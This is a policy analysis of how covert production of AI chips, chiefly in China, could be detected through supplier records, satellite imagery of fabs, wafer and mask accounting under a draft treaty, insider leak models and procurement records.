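Supplier records failed to identify Huawei as the real customer for processor dies made by TSMC. US restrictions in 2020 cut Huawei off from TSMC's advanced production. Companies acting for Huawei then ordered the dies under their own names, and TSMC made them and shipped them to China. SemiAnalysis identified the chip designers Bitmain and Sophgo as part of the supply route and blamed TSMC for weak checks on who its end customers were. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei.

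According to press reports in October 2024, TechInsights, a laboratory that takes chips apart for clients, had opened a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC alerted the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo.

It took longer to learn how many dies Huawei had. At the end of that October, SemiAnalysis reported thousands of wafers, which it considered a low volume compared with Huawei's production in China. Government officials later told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them. At about 80 dies per wafer, two million dies would take at least 25,000 wafers, even if every die worked. SemiAnalysis later raised its figure to the 2.9 million dies mentioned earlier.

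Two million dies are enough for a million Ascend 910Cs. CSIS's sources said about 75 percent survived packaging, which leaves 750,000 chips, or about 570,000 H100e. That is more than the target in the example above. If this had been a secret rebuild, outsiders would have learned of it after most or all of the processors had been made, with only packaging and installation left.

Trade records could not have settled the matter, because the goods, quantity and country listed could all be correct while the named buyer was a front company. The laboratory succeeded partly because Huawei sells its AI chips, so outsiders can get one to take apart. They could not do this if a state kept every chip in its own data centers.

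TSMC was best placed to notice that a customer was buying chips for Huawei, since it had the chip design and knew how many wafers each customer ordered. IFP reported in 2025 that TSMC faced a possible fine of $1 billion. In January 2025, the United States introduced a list of approved customers for advanced chip production. CSIS expects the list to prevent such purchases but warns that an approved designer could still be tempted to buy for Huawei.

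### A year of memory bought before a ban

Huawei also needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for its dies. In August 2024, Bloomberg reported a leaked US plan to restrict HBM sales to all of China. The controls took effect in December. CSIS puts the interval at about four months, and IFP at nearly six. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei used the time to stockpile enough HBM for at least a year of its planned production. Most came from Samsung, possibly through shell companies. Many Chinese companies could still buy HBM legally then, so hiding the final customer may have been the only irregular part.

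This surge would have been obvious to anyone who knew how much Huawei normally bought. To stockpile a year's supply in six months while continuing production, a company has to buy 18 months' worth, three times its usual rate. To do it in four months, it has to buy at four times the usual rate. Samsung could have seen such an increase in Huawei's orders unless Huawei had split them among enough companies.

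An analyst who saw the orders could not have known their purpose, since other companies that expected the ban had the same reason to buy. The stockpile also made later import records less useful, because for about a year Huawei could make AI chips without importing any memory. An analyst who saw HBM imports stop in 2025 could have wrongly concluded that AI chip production had to stop too.

### The wafer bridge at SMIC

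Accurate import records can also give the wrong idea of what a plant can do. SemiAnalysis describes two SMIC fabs joined by an enclosed bridge. An automated overhead track can carry wafers between them without taking the wafers out of cleanroom air, so the two buildings can operate as one fab.

US rules treat the two fabs as separate, even though a bridge connects them. One makes advanced processors and is on a US list of restricted buyers. The other declares that it makes only older kinds of chip, so it can import many tools that its neighbour can't. If it buys an advanced etch tool, the invoice, customs declaration and delivery address can all be accurate, and the tool may never leave the building. But a wafer from the restricted fab can cross the bridge for etching and then go back.

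SemiAnalysis's evidence of sharing is that the bridge exists. It considers SMIC's denial implausible but does not show what crosses the bridge. An inspector would have to check the production records of individual wafers to find out.

Tools can also change hands after they are imported. CSIS's sources say that two other Chinese companies and a Huawei plant legally bought American equipment, some of which was never used. SMIC acquired the equipment in early 2025 and expected it to help raise 7-nanometre production from 20,000 wafers a month to 50,000 by the end of the year. The import records for that equipment would have shown earlier dates and the original buyers' names.

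SemiAnalysis concludes that regulators should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable. An analyst estimating how many chips a country could make can sensibly do the same and count tools for the whole country. But this makes it harder to judge what the tools are for, because a tool bought for a car-chip plant then also counts toward AI chips.

### How much warning imports give

If a state needs foreign chipmaking tools, its purchases are one of the first signs outsiders can observe. Suppliers can know about them before customs offices do. Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) reports that ASML has begun discussing orders for 2030. Outsiders now have less access to this information because ASML stopped publishing its quarterly orders in 2026, according to HK01.

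Stockpiles can remove most of this warning. In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) expect the several hundred DUV tools already in China to be able to print millions of advanced dies in 2026. A program that needed seven of these tools could skip the 36 months of buying in the earlier slow example. It would then look like a switched fab, which could finish in 21 months, and the first sign would have to come from something other than tool imports.

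Servicing partly makes up for this loss. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2024 that existing Chinese fabs would be badly impaired, and perhaps unable to operate, within six months if the United States cut off foreign equipment and support. If that is still roughly right, even a fab with stockpiled tools would have to keep buying parts and support. A supplier that services a machine may also learn where it is and how heavily the fab uses it. However, SemiAnalysis made the estimate while arguing for stricter controls, and Chinese fabs have since had two years to prepare.

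Imports also become a weaker sign of a secret program as China's domestic tools improve, though the speed varies greatly by type of tool. According to *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026), Chinese companies had 10.2 percent of the world market for etch and cleaning tools in 2025, 9.8 percent for deposition and 0.2 percent for lithography. Their share inside China is much larger. A South Korean newspaper report, *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), cites a Chinese research firm's estimate that domestic tools account for 23 percent of Chinese fabs' spending on new equipment and 35 percent of the tools installed.

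Lithography imports should therefore remain useful to track for longest, but people at ASML disagree about how long. Caixin quotes ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, as saying that Chinese lithography makers have made no significant progress. Martin van den Brink, the company's longtime technology chief, thinks China could become ASML's strongest competitor within five years, according to 鉅亨網. Both men have an interest in the debate over export controls. Euronext reports that a Chinese company, Aishengna, has launched an immersion DUV tool that still needs improvement, and a Chinese EUV machine is at the prototype stage.

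Chinese chipmaking tools can contain foreign parts. Alex Rubin, a former CIA analyst of China, told Nikkei Asia that the country's toolmakers resemble its aircraft industry, which assembles an airliner from many American and European parts. As imports of complete machines fall, analysts would learn more from tracking components such as lenses, lasers and precision stages. But these components are smaller than complete machines and have more ordinary uses, so a diverted shipment would be harder to spot.

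## Spotting a chip plant and judging what it makes

Chipmaking tools, imported or domestic, have to go into a fab, and satellites can see fabs. Few states try to hide one, because there are plenty of ordinary reasons to make chips. An analyst can often find the plant before it starts production, but working out what it makes and for whom is harder.

### What a fab looks like from above

The core of a fab is its cleanroom, a hall with almost no dust in the air. In a big plant it covers tens of thousands of square metres, or several football pitches. Builders use as few columns as they can so that the tools can stand in long rows, and long steel trusses hold up the roof. The floor is an unusually thick concrete slab, because vibrations too faint for a person to feel can blur a printed pattern. A satellite can photograph the slab and trusses only until the roof closes. After that, the fab is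 a large windowless box.

The buildings around a fab are more distinctive than its main building. A fab uses so much nitrogen that a gas company often builds a plant next door, with a tall column and a row of tanks. Another plant makes ultrapure water, and a large fab can need tens of millions of litres a day. Separate buildings hold dangerous chemicals, and scrubbers clean the exhaust before it leaves through the roof. A dedicated substation supplies power day and night, on the order of 100 MW for a large advanced fab.

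Construction typically takes two to three years. The table gives rough timings for a fast build.

| Feature | When it becomes visible | What else has it |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared land, piling, thick slab | First six months | Other heavy industry |
| Long trusses over a hall without columns | Months 6 to 12 | Warehouses, hangars, display factories |
| Dedicated substation | Months 9 to 18 | Data centers, smelters |
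| Gas columns, water plant, chemical stores | Months 12 to 18 | Display and solar-cell factories |
| Roof scrubbers and exhaust ducts | Months 12 to 18 | Chemical and drug plants |
| Crated tools arriving | Months 15 to 24 | Most new factories |
| Cooling-tower steam, full car parks | From about month 18 | Any working factory |

No single feature identifies a chip plant, but all the features together leave few candidates, mainly chip fabs and display-panel factories. Public filings can often show which kind of plant it is, and they contain much more about an openly declared plant. ChinaTechNews' *Wuxi Pours 6 Billion Yuan into Massive Huahong Chip Expansion* (2026) names the state-owned investors that are paying $834 million for a fifth of a new plant, which values the project at about $4.2 billion. It also gives the plant's planned output of about 55,000 wafers a month and its December 2027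 deadline for starting production.

The program of 500,000 H100e described earlier would need only about 3,400 wafers a month, a sixteenth of that output. A 7-nanometre wafer made without EUV probably needs more steps and floor space than the specialty wafers the Wuxi plant will make. Even so, a fab built just for the program would be small. It might draw 10 or 20 MW, compared with more than a gigawatt for the data centers that would use its chips. The state could also put the production line in one corner of a large plant that makes phone or car chips.

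### What images leave open

Two fabs can look identical from outside and be several process generations apart, because the tools that determine the generation are indoors. Images also can't show a plant's yield, its customers or whether its chips have locks.

The best public evidence on process generation has come from taking products apart. When Huawei released a new phone in 2023, the laboratory TechInsights examined its processor and found that SMIC had made it with a 7-nanometre process, as IET reports. In December 2025 TechInsights found an improved version of SMIC's process in a newer phone, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025).

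A teardown can also identify a manufacturer that the seller doesn't name. In one Huawei phone, TechInsights found memory packages with no maker's marks on the outside, but traced the storage to China and the working memory to South Korea. TechInsights' *A Tale of Two Foundries (TSMC and HLMC) and One Design House* compares one Huawei chip design as made by TSMC and by a Chinese manufacturer.

Teardowns only work on chips that outsiders can buy. Huawei claims to have shipped more than 100 million devices with its own phone processors since 2023, according to Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026), so samples are easy to get. But even when a chip is on open sale, the laboratory results come months after the fab made it.

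A plant's tools limit what it can make, so tool deliveries can give earlier evidence of its output. But outsiders often learn which tools a plant used only when someone with inside knowledge tells them. Koc and Hawkins (2024), in *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor*, cited people familiar with the matter who said SMIC had used American technology to make Huawei's 2023 phone chip. Their article appeared more than six months after the phone came out.

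Analysts use ownership records to identify the customer and mostly depend on insiders to learn the yield. Whether the chips have locks is the hardest thing to establish without access, because someone has to examine the chips.

### The fabs linked to Huawei

In August 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a trade group, warned that Huawei was building a secret network of fabs. Reuters' *Huawei is building secret network for chips, trade group warns* (2023) reports at least two plants acquired, three more under construction and an estimated $30 billion in state funding. Many outlets carried the story, but they all relied on one Bloomberg report about one presentation to the SIA's members. According to TechNode (2023), neither Huawei nor the SIA responded. The SIA also has a commercial interest in the matter. Its members, as listed by Mobile World Live, include TSMC, Samsung and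 Intel, which compete with Chinese fabs, and ASML, which sells to them.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions* names five plants. Huawei had acquired fabs from Jinhua, a memory maker in Fujian, and SiEn, in Qingdao. It was helping to build fabs for two Shenzhen companies, Pengxinwei (PXW) and Pensun (PST). The fifth belonged to SwaySure, a state-backed memory company that would supply Huawei. Tom's Hardware expected the plants to make ordinary chips with older processes and ruled out advanced processors. Anyone who relied on this account would have known about the network but seen no threat to controls on AI chips.

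Ownership records did not directly link the Shenzhen companies to Huawei. Tsai and Li report in *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition* that a Shenzhen city government fund wholly owns the companies, and that none of them publicly acknowledges a connection with Huawei. Other links are more suggestive. eeNews Europe reports that a former Huawei executive runs PXW, and Tsai and Li cite a 2023 Bloomberg report that Huawei and the fund had both invested in several of the companies.

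In May 2025 the Financial Times published satellite images of three sites in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen near Huawei's headquarters. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China* describes the other evidence: interviews with people familiar with the sites, visits near them, and their shared, distinctive building style. One site would make 7-nanometre phone and AI processors for Huawei, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025). SwaySure ran another, and SiCarrier, a toolmaker that came out of a Huawei laboratory, ran the third.

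Good images didn't settle basic facts about Huawei's own site. TrendForce's summary describes a plant that was nearly built but at least a year from full operation. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*, summarising the same newspaper report, describes the plant as already producing chips. Tsai and Li's sources think the building probably belongs to SwaySure. Later evidence favours TrendForce's timeline. Patel and colleagues found that Huawei still outsourced all its high-volume production in September 2025. ChinaTechNews' *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026), a reprint of a TechRadar article, describes Huawei as still relying on SMIC for its processors in July 2026.

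### Eleven fabs and a memory plant

Another widely repeated figure, that Huawei controls about eleven fabs, comes from The Elec, a South Korean trade publication that cited industry sources in May 2025. As tbreak points out, the figure that reappeared in July 2026 was this 2025 count.

The count is doubtful. Tsai and Li, who relay it, list five production fabs for SiEn and two each for PXW and PST, and they cite satellite analysis for three at SwaySure. Those already total twelve without Jinhua, which they also list as running active production lines.

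They also relay a claim that at least five of the eleven fabs can make chips more advanced than 7 nanometres. Two years earlier, Tom's Hardware had put PST's plant at 28 to 40 nanometres and SiEn's at 28 to 180. TechInsights called Huawei's December 2025 phone chip, made by SMIC, the most advanced Chinese manufacturing to date. Lesser-known plants may have overtaken SMIC without selling any chips a laboratory could examine, but the claim needs better evidence than anonymous sources.

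The July 2026 reports also described a large plant in Shenzhen for DRAM, the ordinary working memory whose dies are also stacked to make HBM. *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, 2026) describes a partnership between Huawei, SwaySure and the Chinese government. it-daily's *China’s Memory Manufacturing Push* gives a planned capacity of 140,000 wafers a month. If that figure is right and SwaySure could turn the dies into HBM, the plant could ease one of the tightest limits on Huawei's AI chips.

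However, Slashdot's *Is Huawei Building Its Own DRAM Fab?* quotes an article that found no independent confirmation and traced many of the technical details to a single account on X. Marees's forum post, *Huawei to make its own (HBM) memory via (unofficial) subsidiary SwaySure*, quotes more of the article, which adds that the 140,000 figure is not new and that public records show SwaySure's production line already operating. Part of the "new" plant may therefore already exist.

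Huawei denies links to SiCarrier and SwaySure, according to TecnoAndroid, and has rejected reports that it runs a network of state-backed fabs, according to it-daily. These denials are weak evidence either way, since Huawei would have reason to deny the reports whether or not they were true. The denials could also be accurate in a narrow sense, because a city fund owns the Shenzhen companies. According to ChinaTechNews, the strongest corroboration is the US government's decision to put Huawei's alleged affiliates on its trade blacklist, which implies that officials think the companies work together. The officials' judgement is informed, but outsiders can't check the evidence behind it.

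The reports about the network, even if all true, aren't evidence of a covert rebuild. A company under US sanctions has a commercial reason to hide its ownership of a fab, because it wants to keep buying restricted tools. New fabs are also common in China. Tom's Hardware put the number of planned chip plants at about 23 in 2023, and its article *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030* reports that CXMT runs three memory fabs and is considering a sixth.

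### From groundbreaking to first report

Only the three Guanlan plants have both a known year when construction began and a first report that can be dated. TrendForce and heise online say construction began in 2022 but don't give a month, so the time between the start of construction and the first report is a range for each plant.

| Plant | First public report | Delay from start of construction |
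|---|---|---|
| SwaySure, the company and its memory plans | About June 2022 | Six months at most |
| SwaySure, its link to Huawei | August 2023 | 8 to 20 months |
| SiCarrier | May 2025 | 28 to 40 months |
| Huawei's own production line | May 2025 | 28 to 40 months |

The first row relies on an EqualOcean article about SwaySure that appears to date from June 2022. The last two delays could be overestimates, since Chinese notices may have mentioned the sites earlier and the SIA may have counted Huawei's line under another company's name. No delay can be calculated for the other plants, because Jinhua's and SiEn's already existed when Huawei reportedly acquired them, and the 2023 reports on PXW's and PST's don't give a start date.

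SwaySure's plans were public almost at once, but its reported link to Huawei took at least eight months longer to come out. The SwaySure and SiCarrier buildings were finished in 2024, according to TecnoAndroid, so the images appeared after construction had ended. The delay came from the lack of a reason to look at those particular buildings and ask whose they were, not from a lack of pictures, since the Financial Times could compare images from 2022 and 2025.

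If TrendForce's account is right, the report on Huawei's own line still came at least a year before full operation. Evidence of Huawei's intent appeared much earlier. In November 2020 the Los Angeles Times (2020) carried a report, based on engineers and executives familiar with the project, that Huawei was planning a chip plant that would start with 45-nanometre chips and reach 20 nanometres by late 2022. The report did not identify a particular building, but it came more than a year before work at Guanlan began.

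### An existing fab that changes what it prints

A state that already has an advanced fab can make ungoverned chips on an existing production line. The tools, gases, power draw and number of wafers can stay the same, so images from before and after would match. Anyone who took apart the chips on sale would still find locks.

How much a manufacturer has to change to make chips without the lock depends on how the lock works. A lithography tool prints each layer of a chip using a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern, and an advanced chip needs several dozen masks. If the lock is a block of circuitry, removing it requires new masks for at least some layers. But if the manufacturer activates the lock after printing, for example by blowing fuses on the die, it could skip that step and use the same masks, and an inspector who saw only the fab would find nothing wrong.

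For this reason it makes sense to monitor the later stages too. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, drafted rules for this in November 2025. Their *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* covers processor and HBM fabs, testing, packaging and assembly, and then follows each chip until it is installed in a declared data center. There would be few processor fabs to monitor at first, because most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process, and the draft estimates that only two or three plants can run it.

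### Counting wafers, masks and scrap

The draft leaves the methods of monitoring to an annex, but the main checks follow from how a fab works. Inspectors would start by checking whether every wafer that went in is accounted for:

$$M = W_{\text{started}} - W_{\text{shipped}} - W_{\text{scrapped}} - \Delta W_{\text{in process}}$$

Here *M* is the number of missing wafers over some period, and the last term is the change in the number still on the production line. Wafers can be counted exactly, so *M* should be zero if the plant's operator is honest. They usually travel in sealed carriers of 25, and the program's 3,400 wafers a month would fill 136 carriers. An inspector who counted carriers would have a good chance of noticing that many, but one who only read the plant's records might miss them, because the operator could leave the wafers out.

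A plant could hide diverted chips better by reporting working dies as scrap. Suppose it starts 20,000 wafers of governed AI chips a month, each with room for 80 dies, or 19.2 million dies a year. The program needs 1.32 million working dies, about 7 percent of that total. If the plant's true yield were 40 percent, it could declare 33 percent, report the extra working dies as defective and divert them, with every wafer still accounted for. To catch this, inspectors would have to count the rejected dies, test a sample of them and watch the plant destroy the rest.

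Masks are easier to control because there are few of them. Fabs already have machines that compare a mask with its design file to look for defects, and inspectors could use the same method to check that a mask matches an approved design. They could then seal the approved masks and record each use. Chip designers would object most, because their design files are among their most valuable secrets.

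Nuclear inspectors have long used cameras and seals, and the MIRI draft quotes the International Atomic Energy Agency as having more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals in place. The draft also cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors monitor factory exits and weigh or X-ray any vehicle big enough to carry a missile. Watching the exits would work much less well at a fab, because a year's production of 1.32 million dies would amount to about 0.7 cubic metres of silicon and fit in one truck. Cameras would be more useful where workers cut, test and discard dies.

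Inspectors can check their count of processor dies by also monitoring the plants that make memory. A state that diverted dies for this program would also need 5.3 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so it would have to falsify records at a memory plant too. This check fails if the state stockpiled HBM before monitoring began or uses chips that don't need it.

### When inspectors lose access

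Under the MIRI draft, a plant that inspectors can't monitor has to stop making AI chips until the treaty's technical body accepts its monitoring again. Inspectors would also oversee the closure or conversion of a monitored plant, so a state couldn't claim to have closed or converted it while still making chips there.

These rules make a refusal of access more informative. A state may have an innocent reason to keep inspectors out, such as a chemical leak or a fear of industrial espionage, and it can show good faith by stopping production. If it shuts inspectors out and keeps making AI chips, it has broken the agreement, whether or not the chips carry locks. Outsiders can tell from cooling-tower steam, deliveries and full car parks whether the plant is running, but not whether it has switched to other products, which the draft would allow. A few days of continued work would be weak evidence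 of a violation, because stopping a fab abruptly can ruin the wafers on the line.

Inspectors losing access could also give a much earlier warning than waiting for chips to go missing. In the earlier example of a switched fab, a shortage of locked chips gave ten months of warning. If the state instead shut inspectors out on the day it started the rebuild, and other governments took two months to reject its explanation, they would have 19 months of warning before the rebuild finished in month 21. A careful state would therefore probably let the inspectors stay and understate its yield.

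## Reading hiring, secrecy and procurement records

A state that lies to inspectors about its chip yield needs engineers who know the true figure and keep quiet about it. Every way of getting ungoverned chips depends on people who know about the work and keep it secret, though some need far more of them than others. Smuggling takes buyers and middlemen. A new fab takes process engineers who have raised yields before. Building lithography tools takes specialists in optics and lasers, and few people outside ASML, Nikon, Canon and their suppliers have done that work.

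These specialists are hard to replace because they learned much of what they know on the job. The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* quotes Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV researcher at Hanyang University in South Korea, as saying that controlling particles and hydrogen inside an EUV machine takes decades of accumulated know-how. A state could train its own people, but hiring experienced ones is faster, and their former colleagues may notice that they have left.

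Switching an existing fab requires almost no new hires, but many of its current staff could notice the change. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an interviewee from hardware manufacturing who said that many people at a chipmaker normally learn of any change to a chip's masks. Several layers of staff must approve the change, software enforces those approvals, and engineers test the chips for anomalies. A state could exempt a secret design from these steps, but employees might notice the exemption too. Fewer people would have to know if the fab activates the chips' locks after printing, because the masks would stay the same.

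### Job advertisements and missing papers

Job advertisements can appear very early, because an employer has to find people before they can build anything. An advertisement for an etch engineer means little in a country with dozens of fabs. Very high pay, or a request for skills that no declared project needs, is more informative. In March 2025 a state optics institute in Changchun offered lithography researchers with doctorates "uncapped" salaries and research grants of up to 4 million yuan ($560,000), according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). The offer was public on the institute's website and looked like ordinary competition for scientists.

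Researchers who join a secret program may also stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. An analyst can now look for similar gaps by counting the papers and patents of each researcher in a field. When one researcher stops publishing, the cause is usually ordinary, such as a company job or a promotion. It is more suspicious when a whole group stops at once, but this would also happen if a company hired the group.

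Patents can also show how far a program has got. Soha's *Cuộc đua máy quang khắc* (2026) reports that an analyst at the bank UBS used Chinese patents, particularly for light sources and lasers, to estimate that China is roughly where ASML was in 2004. ASML had built its first working EUV prototype in 2001. The estimate fits what insiders told Reuters about China's own prototype, although the analyst may have known about that report.

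A lack of records is harder to interpret when the machine supposedly exists. Aishengna reportedly began producing its immersion DUV tool in 2026. Soha finds it suspicious that a machine this important has left no traces in orders for parts, specialised job advertisements or scientific papers. The company may have exaggerated, or it may be good at keeping secrets. An analyst can't tell which without knowing how many such traces a real program of this kind normally leaves.

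Analysts could also look for engineers who disappear from professional networks such as LinkedIn. A former employer such as ASML is better placed to notice a pattern, but European privacy law limits its ability to track people who have left. This sign also fails for some of the most valuable recruits. The Chinese EUV project sought out recently retired engineers, who aren't expected to announce new jobs.

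### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The project's secrecy makes it a useful proxy for how a state might hide scarce specialists, though it was not a covert rebuild.

Former ASML engineers built the prototype by reverse-engineering the company's machines. The team included recently retired engineers born in China, who had sensitive knowledge and faced fewer professional constraints. They were hired in a recruitment drive that began in 2019 and offered signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), plus help with buying a home. The drive also recruited Lin Nan, who had led ASML's work on light sources. He remained visible in public records after the move, because his team at a Shanghai institute filed eight patents on EUV light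 sources in 18 months.

One engineer at the laboratory received an identity card in a false name along with his bonus, and then recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and put them back together while a camera films each desk. Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers at companies and institutes across the country, and keeps its own teams apart so that few employees know the scope of the work. Staff on its chip teams often sleep on site during the working week. Intermediary companies sometimes hide who is buying the parts.

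| Date | Event | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | China starts recruiting chip experts abroad | Readers of government policy documents |
| 2020 or earlier | Huawei recruiters approach ASML staff in the Netherlands | Those staff, and anyone they told |
| Early 2025 | The prototype generates EUV light | Insiders |
| March 2025 | The Changchun institute advertises "uncapped" salaries | Anyone |
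| April 2025 | Dutch intelligence warns about Chinese recruitment of high-tech staff | Anyone |
| December 2025 | Reuters reports the prototype | Anyone |

The first hiring signs were public about six years before the report, but they were as consistent with hiring across China's chip industry as with work on this machine. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) mentions a China watcher who called the affair a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. That seems a little harsh, at least on the hiring evidence. The authorities did warn about recruitment, but nobody could have inferred from a general warning that a working prototype existed.

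The public learned of this program's prototype when people who knew about it talked to reporters. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor, but a roof hides it from satellites. The Financial Times had published satellite images of a toolmaker's site in Shenzhen seven months earlier, but they did not reveal the prototype.

They talked late in the program but well before it reached its goal. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, and people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Outsiders therefore had roughly two to five years of warning before the first chips could be made, and more before any large-scale production.

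### News since the report

As of August 2026, the prototype had produced no chips, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). Ahn told The Korea Herald that China could demonstrate an EUV machine once but was unlikely to have one fit for high-volume production within a decade.

Chinese companies have since become more open about EUV. Lianhe Zaobao's *华为余承东：中国正研发极紫外光刻设备* reports that Yu Chengdong, a senior Huawei executive, told foreign media in September 2026 that China was developing EUV equipment. He gave no timetable and did not describe its progress. Langdao Silex, a startup founded in 2024, then showed a prototype EUV light source at a Shanghai trade fair and promised commercial use within three to five years. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports a claimed output of over 15 watts and notes that the company did not switch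 the light source on. ASML's early production models had sources of 125 to 150 watts, still far too little for high-volume manufacturing.

Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) think such announcements may be meant to weaken export controls or attract funding. Nobody has publicly linked the light source to the Shenzhen laboratory, so it reveals little about the laboratory. Outsiders can now be fairly confident that China has an EUV program, but they don't know how far along it is.

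### The chance that somebody talks

A simple model shows how the risk of a leak grows with the size of a program. Suppose there are *N* insiders, and each has the same chance *p* of revealing the program in a given year, regardless of what the others do. The chance of at least one leak in that year is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

With 2,000 insiders and a *p* of 0.05 percent, this gives about 63 percent.

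| Insiders | *p* = 0.005% | *p* = 0.05% | *p* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 500 | 2.5% | 22% | 92% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

The answer depends heavily on *p*, which nobody can measure for a secret program. The EUV project suggests that the 63 percent figure is too high. If each of 2,000 people had a 0.05 percent chance of exposing the project every year, the chance of six years without a leak would have been about one in 400. The project probably started with fewer people, and intelligence agencies may have heard leaks that they kept to themselves. Another likely reason that no leak became public is that most of the engineers didn't know enough to expose the project. At the same *p*, about 330 people with full knowledge would produce an average of one leak in six years.

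The important secret in a rebuild is its purpose. If only 100 of the 2,000 insiders know that the chips will have no locks, the chance that any of them reveals this in a given year is 5 percent. The other 1,900 could still reveal that a secret plant exists, which might be enough to justify an inspection.

Insiders also don't act independently, because they live under the same surveillance and fear the same punishment. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that security is so tight that nobody can talk, and a 50 percent chance that each person's *p* is 0.1 percent. The average is still 0.05 percent, but the chance of a leak in the first year falls from 63 to 43 percent. The chance of a leak at any point can never exceed 50 percent, however long the program runs. Dependence can also lead to more leaks. A political crisis might make many people willing to talk at once, and a reporter who has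 found one source can use that person's account to find others.

A leak has no effect if nobody hears or believes it. In *The myth of China's stolen EUV machine meets reality*, Jacobs dismissed the prototype as a nonfunctional patchwork of scavenged parts, while Reuters's sources said it was generating EUV light. By both accounts it had made no chips, so a reader could easily have taken the leak as a reason not to worry. If only one in four insiders who talked reached someone willing to act, the 63 percent would fall to 22 percent. Well-placed defectors have exposed some nuclear programs, and a single one could matter more than many junior staff because officials would be more likely to believe him.

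### Whistleblowers and interviews

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes ways to make leaks more likely and ensure that someone hears them. Like Wasil and colleagues, it suggests financial rewards and regular in-person meetings with verifiers. It also suggests allowing anonymous reports and letting employees see some of their employer's declarations. Seeing these declarations would be particularly useful if a fab understated its yield, because an engineer who knew the true figure would recognize that the declared one was false.

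Interviews can expose a violation even if nobody intends to reveal it, because people who have agreed to lie may contradict each other, especially about details they didn't rehearse. The proposal limits questions to an agreed list to protect legitimate secrets, but the state would then know which answers to rehearse. The proposal also says better lie detectors would help, but recommends against developing them because governments could abuse them.

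These methods are cheap and ready to use, whereas many technical checks on AI chips still need years of research. But nobody knows how well they would work against a small group of carefully chosen people under surveillance. To gauge the size of AI projects, the paper counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. At a *p* of 0.05 percent, the yearly chance of a leak would be 13 percent for the first group and 47 percent for the second. AI systems that can do more of the research would shrink such groups, although people would still have to build and maintain the data centers.

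Relying on the state's cooperation is a bigger problem when looking for a secret rebuild. Verifiers can interview the staff of a declared fab, but they can't ask to meet people at a laboratory they've never heard of. They could still ask declared staff which colleagues had left and where they went. A cluster of unexplained transfers would be worth investigating, though a promising new product line could also cause it. The paper notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

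### Chips in purchasing records

Purchasing records can show what an organisation wants even when its employees say nothing. C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit, searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. The buyers included the chips in much larger contracts and routed those contracts through companies without credentials. A search of contract titles for AI chips could therefore have missed them.

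C4ADS also used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* notes that Vietnam has chip-testing plants, so some chips may have gone there for innocent reasons. But some records for expensive shipments listed no weight or freight cost, and some declared values were suspiciously round. The article also says that the US government provides most of C4ADS's funding, which is a reason to check C4ADS's interpretation of the records but not to dismiss the records themselves.

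At the average price of the 56 chips, about $30,000 each, the diverted shipments would have contained about 450 more. The combined total of about 500 chips is roughly a thousandth of the 500,000 H100e program described earlier, and far below estimates of total smuggling. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the total, because it counted only chips named in the documents.

Military tenders show the same pattern of many small requests. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, April 2026) gives early results from a study of thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced US-designed AI hardware, including one from a military laboratory that wanted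 sixteen Nvidia H100s to help model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. They say they can't judge from these documents how much US hardware the military uses.

Thubron's *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* describes a larger review of about 3,800 records by the data company WireScreen. The review found about 500 military requests for Nvidia products between 2019 and 2025, many of them for a single server with eight chips. If every request had been for one such server and had succeeded, the total would be 4,000 chips.

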